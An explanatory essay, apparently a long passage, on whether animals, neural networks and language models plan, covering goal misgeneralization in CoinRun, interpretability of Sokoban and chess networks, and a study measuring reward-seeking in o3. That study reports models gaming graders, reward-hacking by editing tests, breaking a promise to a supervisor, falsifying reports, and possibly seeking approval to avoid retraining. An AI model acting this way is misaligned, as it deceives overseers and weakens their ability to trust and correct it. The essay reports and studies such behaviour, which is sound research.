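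| Magic carpet story | 0.76 |
| Spaceship story | 0.79 |

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue from these results that people who understand the task mostly plan. But when another laboratory gave the magic carpet story to 59 people, their choices again looked like a mixture of planning and model-free learning, even after the researchers excluded anyone who had failed a question about the instructions. Better instructions may well increase planning, but it is still unclear whether they remove model-free learning.

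The argument that a planner with a wrong model can look model-free doesn't depend on this replication. For example, Feher da Silva and Hare simulated a planner that learned faster after common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) than after rare ones (0.2). Someone might learn this way if they thought rare transitions were flukes whose results didn't count for much.

Suppose the best characters on both screens start at 0.5. After a common transition, a coin raises the pink character to 0.9, which makes A worth 0.16 more than B. After a rare transition, a coin raises the blue character only to 0.6, which makes A worth 0.04 less than B. Averaged over the two transitions, a coin makes this planner more likely to repeat its choice. The standard analysis treats such an effect as model-free learning, and it classified the simulated planner as a mixture of model-free learning and planning. The analysis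 also misclassified a planner that believed one first-stage symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it.

The spaceship version made it possible to check this in people, because different first-stage pictures could mean the same thing. A model-free learner that won after choosing one picture should favour that picture, but not a different one with the same meaning. People's remaining tendency to repeat rewarded choices was about as strong for either picture. This suggests that they were responding to the pictures' meaning, so a mistaken model explains the tendency better than simple model-free learning does.

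### A planner trained without planning

Model-free training can also produce choices that look model-based. A recurrent neural network feeds its activity back into itself, which lets it retain information about earlier events. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained such networks on series of related problems. A model-free procedure slightly adjusted the connections after each outcome. The researchers then fixed the connections and gave the networks new problems.

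The networks could still learn after their connections were fixed. When one had to choose between two levers with unknown chances of reward, it tried both and gradually settled on the better one, so it must have been keeping track of rewards in its ongoing activity. In another task, this kind of learning had a rate thousands of times higher than the 0.00005 that the researchers had used to train the connections.

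In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a recurrent network trained this way did a version of the two-step task that made planning more worthwhile. Its choices showed the interaction that researchers normally take as a sign of model-based control. The network performed at chance when the experimenters stopped giving it its rewards as input, so its success depended on information about recent rewards.

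The model-free training didn't determine what process the trained network would use, and the network's choices don't show that it planned. It had plenty of practice, and Akam and colleagues would expect a well-practiced learner to discover which screen is currently more likely to lead to a reward and learn a fixed response for each case. Choosing between these explanations requires new tests or examining the network's internal workings, as researchers have done with networks that play games.

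### Storing predictions instead of planning

The learner that Russek and colleagues simulated, which stores predictions of where its actions lead, uses what researchers call the successor representation. For each situation or action, the learner stores how often it expects to visit every other situation afterwards, with visits further in the future counting for less. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting at s, and R(s′) is the reward at s′, then the value of s is

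V(s) = sum over all s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

The learner builds up M from experience, so it doesn't have to imagine a sequence of steps when it chooses.

In the two-step task, this learner could store that A leads to the pink screen 0.7 times per trial and to the blue screen 0.3 times. If it looks up what each screen is now worth, it gets the same values as the planner and shows the same interaction. It would also pass the test with the spoiled pellets. Both tests can therefore rule out simple model-free learning without showing that the subject planned.

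An experimenter can separate stored predictions from planning by changing where paths lead rather than what the rewards are worth. Suppose a person learns that door A opens into a north corridor ending at a box with £10, and door B into a south corridor ending at a box with £1. The experimenter then changes where the corridors lead and starts the person inside them a few times, so that the person can discover the change without using either door.

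| What changes | Model-free learner | Successor representation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boxes swap contents | A | B | B |
| The corridors lead to the opposite boxes | A | A | B |

In the second row, the successor learner has stored that door A eventually leads to the £10 box. It has seen that the north corridor now leads to the £1 box, but it hasn't been through door A since, so its stored prediction is out of date. The planner works out that door A leads to the north corridor and then to the £1 box, so it chooses door B. Outdated predictions also make the successor learner fail a detour test.

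Even a person who chooses B in both tests might not have planned when choosing. Daw and colleagues mention Dyna, a type of program that uses a model of the world to generate imaginary experiences and trains a model-free learner on them. A person could do something similar during a break, by thinking through the new corridors and updating what they remember about the doors. To test this, the experimenter could keep some people busy during the break and let others rest. If only the rested people chose B, they had probably updated their memory of the doors during the break.

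The two-step task can also include changes of this kind. Akam and colleagues suggest sometimes reversing the transitions, so that A leads mainly to the blue screen and B to the pink one. A learner with the rule "if blue is good, choose B" would then go to the wrong screen. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) uses a version in which a cue announces each reversal. The cue makes it easier to tell a planner from a learner that stores where A usually leads, because the planner can change its first choice immediately, while the other learner has to try A again. The first few reversals would be the most informative, because after many of them a learner could memorize the right response to each combination of cue and rewarded screen.

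### Learning the strategy from the choices

All these analyses compare strategies that researchers have already thought of. If people do something else, the best-fitting mixture of planning and model-free learning may still fit badly. In their tests with the carpet and spaceship stories, Feher da Silva and Hare found large differences between people's choices and those the fitted mixture predicted.

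A newer approach is to train a neural network to predict people's choices without specifying in advance which strategies they might use. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 language models on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. A model with 0.6 billion connection weights predicted new participants' choices about as well as Centaur, an earlier model with 70 billion. When the researchers hid what people had seen and the feedback they received, the models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned, so they weren't relying only on patterns in earlier choices.

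Such a network can show roughly how predictable people are. If it predicts choices much better than the standard mixture does, the mixture is missing something. But Oh and Gobet say their models don't explain how people arrive at a choice. They also found the smaller models did worse on new kinds of experiment, so their estimates are most reliable for tasks like those in the training data.

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to propose strategies, to seek a readable explanation of behavior. For the two-step task, the proposals are compared with a simple model-free learner and with a mixture with three adjustable numbers: a learning rate, how consistently the learner picks the better option, and the mixing weight w. This could find strategies that researchers have missed, but a proposal that fits existing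 data best still needs to be tested in a new experiment where it and its rivals predict different choices.

The same caution applies to language models. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines Centaur's results on the two-step task and lists three things any agent needs to perform it: gradual learning from feedback, a way to evaluate first choices using the transitions, and a memory that lasts from the first choice to the result. Akam and colleagues' simulations are evidence against the second requirement. Their learner with a fixed response to each rewarding screen did about as well as the planner without using the transitions to evaluate A or B.

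## Game-playing networks that seem to plan

One of the recurrent networks trained on the two-step task made choices that looked like planning, but researchers couldn't tell from the choices alone how the network arrived at them. With a network, researchers can also record the numbers it computes, change some of them in the middle of a game, and see whether the next move changes.

### A coin in the wrong place

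CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places, so that the right end no longer predicted where the coin was. The network still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right end.

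A character that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained network got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained network may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

The network could have learned to go right or to go to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The character reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But training also produced a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is coming, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. Someone who saw only those estimates would have expected the character to stop there.

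More varied training largely prevented the mistake. The mistake became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the network to handle coins placed anywhere.

The moved coin shows that the network had the wrong target, but not whether it planned how to get there.

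| Test | Rule: "go right and jump over obstacles" | Planner aiming for the right end | Planner aiming for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right end | Reaches it | Reaches it | Reaches it |
| Coin in the middle | Runs past it | Runs past it | Takes it |
| Only route to the end starts by going left | Gets stuck | Goes left first | Goes left first |

Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Another of their experiments, which comes a little closer to the last row, trained a network to guide a mouse through mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner, and the mazes would often have forced it to turn away from the corner first. But these mazes have no loops, so a mouse that followed one wall would also get there eventually.

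They also propose measuring whether behaviour is goal-directed by comparing how likely a path is under an agent pursuing some goal and under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed. The method is a good test of whether behaviour looks optimal for some goal, but it uses only the path, so it can't identify the process that produced it.

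### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of recurrent network that learns to play Sokoban well through model-free training. The standard version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It solves more puzzles when given extra passes before its first move, which could be true of either a planner or a complicated set of rules.

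In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of one of these networks. They say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influence its actions.

They began with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Each layer of this network has 32 activations for every square of the grid. From those 32 numbers, the probe had to say whether the network would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. It gave each of the five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never) a score:

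score = w1 × g1 + w2 × g2 + … + w32 × g32

The g's are the activations, and the w's are weights the probe has learned for that answer. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. It has only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle on its own. Probes that received the board instead of the activations did far worse, so the network must have computed much of this information about its future pushes.

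A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore built 200 levels in which the character could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could. The network normally took the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the correct direction to those at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route when they changed the activations in its last layer.

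| Route | Using the probe's weights | Using random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Character's | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network evidently acts on the route it has stored, but it might have produced that route with a rule, without comparing alternatives. Bush and colleagues' evidence that it evaluates routes comes partly from individual examples. In one, the network starts with a direct route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one that works. They also made the character stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra passes. Over those passes, the routes that the probes read out matched the network's later moves more closely.

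Other examples show the network planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, which would be hard for a learner that had only stored where its actions usually lead.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it planned, without showing them the 2025 results. On average, the agents rediscovered 8.3 of the 11 main findings. They did best at reading future moves from the activations and worse at changing the network's behaviour. Chung worked on both studies, so this isn't a fully independent check, but it suggests that finding a plan is easier than showing that the network uses it.

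### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure that produces these plans. Their network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. In 59 of them, the numbers show where a box or the character will move later. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

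The network builds a box's route from both ends. It marks squares next to the box and the target, then extends the marks until they meet, turning only where it has to. If a box is six squares from a target and the network adds one square at each end per round, the two halves meet after three rounds. If a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along the route and erase it, so another route can replace it. When the researchers made the numbers at one wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

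If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. The shorter route usually wins because its two halves meet sooner, and the network doesn't seem to compare the routes' lengths. Favoring shorter routes suits the training, which deducted 0.1 points for every step.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network chooses a route by its length or by how soon it is completed. They wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route had two squares missing, the network chose the long one. When the long route had three squares missing and the short one had two, it chose the short one. The network was using the first route to connect as a cue for the shortest one.

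The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, which, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, must search through possible plans and explicitly represent an objective. The evidence for a search is strong, but the objective is less clear, because the network represents the target squares but seems not to represent the penalty for each step. Even so, it builds alternative routes, discards bad ones and acts on the one that remains, which is closer to internal optimization than anything researchers have shown in a reed warbler or a fielder.

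The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, then returns to the first. This saves steps, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't know what determines when it switches. Moving the character by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also make the network choose a different plan for no good reason. It may well use some rules of thumb alongside the search.

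A network can also fail because its search is too weak. This one, trained on 10 × 10 grids, can't solve a certain zigzag puzzle on grids larger than 15 × 15 because its activations weaken as the route gets longer. When the researchers multiplied some of its connection weights by 1.2, it could solve the puzzle on grids up to 25 × 25. Someone who saw only the original failures might have concluded that the network had just memorized patterns from small grids.

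### Chess solutions that disappear

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network, which suggests moves, with a search program that explores what would happen after them. But the network also plays well without the search program, and any looking ahead then has to happen inside its 15 layers.

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of such look-ahead in puzzles that the network solved. They looked for signs of the player's second move before the network had made the first. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes three of these tests.

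The first experiment used activation patching. The researchers made a small change to a position, such as removing a piece, so that the network no longer favoured the winning move. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the network as it processed the original one. If this made the network much less likely to choose the winning move, it must have been using information about that square. Patching the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect.

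In the second test, researchers cut a connection that carried information from that square to the one where the first move would land, and this also made the winning move less likely. In the third test, probes predicted the second move from the network's activations.

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether this look-ahead determines what the network plays. They used the logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. They found 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong, which they call forgotten puzzles. The same selection criteria gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate.

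The researchers repeated the three tests on the forgotten puzzles to check whether look-ahead fails in these positions and the intermediate layers find the right move by luck. Patching had a similar pattern of effects. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the single connection between the two squares had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same part of the network at once. In one puzzle, cutting that single connection reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes could still predict the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

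The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, so Sandmann and colleagues steered the network by pushing its activations, just before the final layer, towards moves that did less to reduce the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This number alone doesn't prove that the network had found the solutions and rejected them out of caution, because chess puzzles reward attacking play and a more aggressive network might find more sacrifices without looking ahead. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same steering also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. But pushing the activations in random directions helped much less, and in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles the winning move still ranked first until the last step of the final layer. Together with the evidence of look-ahead, these results make it likely that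 the network found the solution and then overrode it.

The final layer is still very useful in ordinary games. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the final layer was rated 1670. With a gap that large, the stronger player normally scores about 97% of the points. The training targets also don't seem to favor the override. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Positions like these probably never came up in training, so a preference for safety that usually works carried over to them.

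How strongly a missed checkmate suggests that a network doesn't look ahead depends on how often a network that does look ahead would act on what it finds. An observer who saw Leela play a quiet move instead of a forced checkmate would probably say that it was following a habit and not looking ahead. Suppose a network without look-ahead misses 90% of such checkmates, while one that always acts on its look-ahead misses 5%. A miss is then 18 times as likely from the network without look-ahead. But if the network with look-ahead overrides it half the time, it will miss about 53%, and a miss is only 1.7 times as likely from the network without it.

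The same problem affects experiments on animals. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is acting out of habit, but some part of its brain may still have worked out that pressing is pointless.

The evidence for search is weaker in Leela than in the Sokoban network. The tests show that Leela represents and uses later moves in the winning line, but they don't show how many other lines it considers or how it compares them.

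### Foragers with a memory

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied networks in a setting closer to an animal's life. Their agents live in a 96 × 96 grid, see only the 9 × 11 squares around them, and have to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food patches run out temporarily, so an agent has to leave and come back later. The researchers used model-free training, then tested the agents in new arenas with the networks' connections fixed.

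The agents first explored in widening loops, then returned by direct routes to patches they had found. They preferred patches where they had eaten less often and tended to avoid those where they had met more predators. Agents without a recurrent memory did much worse. The researchers also trained decoders to use an agent's memory to estimate where it had been and where it would go next.

The researchers describe this behaviour as planning-like, which seems right, but the behaviour doesn't require planning. An agent could remember where its patches are and follow the rule "go back to a patch you haven't used much, unless you met a predator there". Predicting an agent's future position from its memory wouldn't rule this out, because a rule that sends it to a patch also determines where it will be. Some of the agents had also been trained to report their own position, so part of their sense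 of place was deliberately trained. Without this extra training, they did worse in large arenas.

An experimenter could edit the agent's memory, as Bush and colleagues did. If changing the remembered position of one patch sent the agent to the wrong place by a sensible route around obstacles, the agent would be using its memory as a map. To test for planning, the experimenter could block the usual route to a patch and see whether the agent chose another patch when the detour was too long.

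### World models mixed with heuristics

Researchers often ask whether a network has a world model or just a collection of heuristics, which are rules of thumb. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define the term so that experimenters can test for one. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. Let w be the real state of the room, α(w) the camera image, and f the first part of the network's calculation. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g for which

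g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. In other words, a simple probe can read the floor plan from the network's activations.

The definition needs further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned only if an equally simple probe couldn't read it directly from the camera image. It is emergent if the same kind of probe couldn't read it from the output either, and causal if it affects what the network does. The Sokoban network's record of future pushes meets similar conditions, since probes given only the board did much worse and changing the record changed the network's moves.

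This definition covers only the state of the world, not the effects of actions, so a network can have a world model without planning. The equation also only needs to hold approximately. Li and colleagues say that many networks may combine a partial world model with heuristics. Their example is a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, which represents the board internally but still uses many brittle heuristics.

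### Unfamiliar boards and maps for language models

Whether large language models have world models is still contested, according to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). One way to investigate is to change the situation while keeping the rules the same. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in three kinds of chess position, with 500 of each:

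- positions that occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games
- positions reached by 20 random legal moves from the start
- boards with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares

The rules are identical in all three, so a model that had learned how the pieces move should be able to make legal moves in any position. But every model, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, suggested illegal moves much more often as the positions became less familiar. On the random boards, models with little or no reasoning did about as badly as a player choosing legal moves at random.

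This looks like a patchwork of heuristics that works best on boards that resemble familiar games. But random boards probably also contain more checks and exposed kings, which make it harder to find a legal move. The models also had to reconstruct the board from a line of text, so some may have known the rules but misread the position. GPT-5 did better with more reasoning, and the researchers tested the Claude and Gemini models only at their lowest reasoning settings. The results are therefore weak evidence of what these models, or newer ones, can do with more reasoning.

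Changing the objective would be closer to outcome revaluation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses a variant called Horde, in which White has only pawns and Black has a different objective. A network that had only memorized good moves for normal chess should do badly at Horde, but so might a planner whose input didn't indicate that the objective had changed.

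In their grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues also rotated and mirrored the maps and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the language model's performance, which is evidence against it using rules tied to a particular layout. But when two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The model seems to have a fairly general ability to navigate, along with a habit of fetching keys.

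The researchers also compared the model's mistakes with the rough map they had decoded from its activations. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. This suggests that many of its mistakes came from a poor map rather than from pursuing the wrong goal. Some of these moves must have fit the map by chance, though, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid. Probes predicted all of the model's first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

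The evidence that the model uses this information is much weaker than in Sokoban. Patching changed the model's moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. The decoded map may be a by-product of how the model chooses moves, or the model may store the same information in so many places that changing one has little effect.

Some language-model agents keep their world model outside the network. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, and Pleiss and colleagues report that leading models scored below 1% when it was released. According to *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), agents can now largely solve it by writing small programs that simulate the games. Researchers can read these programs without a probe, and could change one rule to see whether the agent's next move follows the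 new one.

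## A language model that follows its grader

Researchers can train a new belief into a language model, but they can't edit one as easily as a line in a program, because most of what the model knows is spread across its connection weights. In 2026, a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a new belief into a model to find out whose wishes it was following.

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers hope the model learns to do what they intended. It could instead learn to work out what the grader will reward, and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model behave identically.

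In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can score well without having any concept of reward, so a high score alone doesn't show reward-seeking. In one of their examples, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

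### Why the researchers didn't just tell the model

The odd-number example suggests an easy test: stating the grader's preference in the prompt and seeing whether the model follows it. But a capable model may not believe the statement, or may recognize the test and do what it thinks the tester wants. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, but an observer who saw only its answer would have thought it cared about users.

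Models often write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning isn't a reliable measure either. Two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least some cases they acted on a belief about the grader without mentioning it.

The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model a little further on invented news articles, memos and academic papers that all treat some claim as true. They used about 4,600 documents for each grader preference they wanted a model to believe in. The documents described what a grader rewards but never showed an AI model acting on it, because a model trained on such examples might simply have copied the behaviour.

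### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Python programmers can build a list with a list comprehension, which is a compact expression, or with a longer for-loop. Suppose the documents describe the grader as rewarding comprehensions, and the model starts to write more of them. It may be doing so to earn the grader's reward, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too.

Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and it spoiled their early tests. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When documents described EU law as preferring comprehensions, the model inferred that the leadership must agree, and switched to comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the tests couldn't identify the one it was trying to please.

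The solution was to put two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team defines the grader gap as

grader gap = rate(grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − rate(grader wants not-f, other party wants f)

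where f is a feature such as comprehensions, and the rate is how often the model's answers have it. Three imaginary models show how this works.

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops | Comprehensions when users want them and the grader wants loops | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 30% | +60 points |
| Follows users | 30% | 90% | −60 points |
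| Has a fixed style | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A model that already writes comprehensions 90% of the time can't increase that by much. The researchers therefore also measure the gap in log-odds:

log-odds gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. An increase from 50% to 75% triples the odds, and so does one from 90% to 96.4%. Both give a log-odds gap of 1.1, although the first is 25 percentage points and the second only about 6.

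### What changed as o3 trained

The team applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Besides comprehensions, they tested two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should recover from errors or stop. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law against each other in every possible pair. The six pairs, three style choices and two directions required 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint.

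The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gap changed comparatively little in the pairs without a grader. The growth was clear on short Python problems but small or uncertain on some other tasks.

The pairs without a grader are a useful control, but they don't rule out the possibility that the grader gap grew only because the model got better at recalling the documents. Suppose a model always sides with the grader when it recalls the documents, and has no preference between users and leadership. If an early checkpoint recalls them 20% of the time and a late one 60%, the grader gap will grow from 20 points to 60, while the gap between users and leadership stays at zero. Højmark and colleagues separately examined improved recall and the late checkpoints' longer reasoning, and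 found that neither adequately explained the growth.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke their promise.

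| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's by about 68. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences.

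Most of the gap comes from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty, because the other copy broke its promise about as often as the late checkpoint had before it saw any documents. The first copy kept its promise even though its documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. The documents may have made both copies more honest just by discussing honesty so much. The researchers suspect this because both beliefs made the early checkpoint break its promise much less than before. But both copies read about honesty, so this doesn't easily explain why they behaved so differently.

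### Checking the method on models with known preferences

Nobody knows in advance which authority o3 favours, so the team also tested the method on models they had trained to have known preferences. They started from gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, and trained one version to favour the grader, one to favour users and one to favour OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. For example, when the grader was set against users, the version trained to favour the grader had a gap of 81 points on comprehensions.

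The version trained to favour users did worse, leaning slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. They gave this explanation after the prediction had failed, which is what Pierce and Ollason criticised in foraging studies. But it has some independent support, because separate checks had found that this version learned its preference least reliably, and its gaps did move towards users compared with the original model.

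A better test used two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to reward-hack, or exploit flaws in the scoring, by editing the tests that were supposed to check their code. A model that had learned only the rule "edit the test file" should not change its coding style when its beliefs about the grader change. But the average grader gap on comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had also reported that Kimi's reward hacking was weaker.

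The method is better at finding reward-seeking than at ruling it out. The researchers had to adjust the documents and the training many times before they got reliable results, and models that could state a new belief when asked often failed to use it in a task. A gap of zero could therefore mean that the grader's preferences don't influence the model or that the model didn't use the new belief. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks.

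### Pleasing the grader by rule

This experiment resembles outcome revaluation, except that the model learns about the change in rewards from documents. A model that wrote double quotes only because they had earned rewards in the past would keep writing them.

But a model could also show a large grader gap by following the rule of thumb "Remember what the grader likes, and do it." Reinforcement learning could teach this rule because following it would usually earn a high score. A model that followed it would adapt to new information about the grader without comparing the consequences of its options.

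One transcript suggests that o3 sometimes compares consequences. In the promise task, the late checkpoint considered admitting that it couldn't finish. It predicted that the tests would then fail and that the grader would fail it too, so it decided to make the promise and break it. This is what an internal optimizer would do. However, the researchers chose the transcript because it was striking, and they warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match its final action closely.

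Højmark and colleagues also cite some evidence from inside another model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found that steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. As with the routes stored in the Sokoban network, this shows that the model uses the information, but not whether it uses it to compare options.

An experimenter could test whether a model follows the rule or optimizes its score by making what the grader likes differ from what scores best. The documents could say that the grader likes single quotes and adds 2 points for them, but that a bug deducts 30 points from one in ten programs that use them. Using single quotes would then lower a program's score by 1 point on average. A model that maximized its expected score should avoid them, while a model that did whatever the grader liked should use them.

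A model that optimizes for approval might value it for its own sake, or it might want to avoid retraining that would change its other goals. The researchers' definition covers both cases, and both would produce a grader gap. Documents saying that nobody will ever use the scores might distinguish them, because a model that wanted approval only to avoid retraining would no longer have a reason to seek it.

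One reader asked the team whether the method works only because nobody has yet trained models to be suspicious of invented documents. A researcher replied that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which would more easily detect that the new claims didn't fit with the rest of their knowledge. The researcher also thought the method could measure other tendencies, such as flattery or secret loyalties. Another reader expected safety training to make the leadership's wishes count for more, and pointed out that a strict company policy on quotation marks is an odd thing for a model to care about. That objection is fair for the style tests but weaker for the honesty test, where the leadership's supposed demand was quite believable.

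### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just a few training levels made the network's mistake much rarer. Reward-seeking may be harder to remove this way. A model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will score well however varied the tasks are, so training won't penalize its reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL*, a post about a toy mathematical model of reinforcement learning, hypothesizes that varied training could even make reward-seeking more common.

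Suppose a company can run 1,000 rounds of training. If it runs them all in one environment, all 1,000 can improve a trick that works only there. If it splits them evenly across 100 environments, only 10 rounds can improve each local trick, while all 1,000 can still improve a strategy that works everywhere.

To test arguments like this one, researchers need to measure what makes a trait more or less common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for describing these factors.

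A trait can spread even when the grader isn't looking for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. When selection is the only thing changing a trait, the equation is

change in average trait = covariance of trait and fitness / average fitness

For example, suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its answers. Those answers earn an average reward of 0.8, and the others earn 0.6, so the overall average is 0.62. If each kind of answer became more common in proportion to its reward, the share that reasons about the grader would rise after one round to 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.62, or about 12.9%. Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in real language models during training.

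The toy model in *Physics of RL* describes how reward-seeking might take over. In each environment,

expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the chance that the model reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on local tricks. Training can raise all three. If s starts out higher than l, and reward-seeking carries over between environments while local tricks mostly don't, then reward-seeking wins once there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs.

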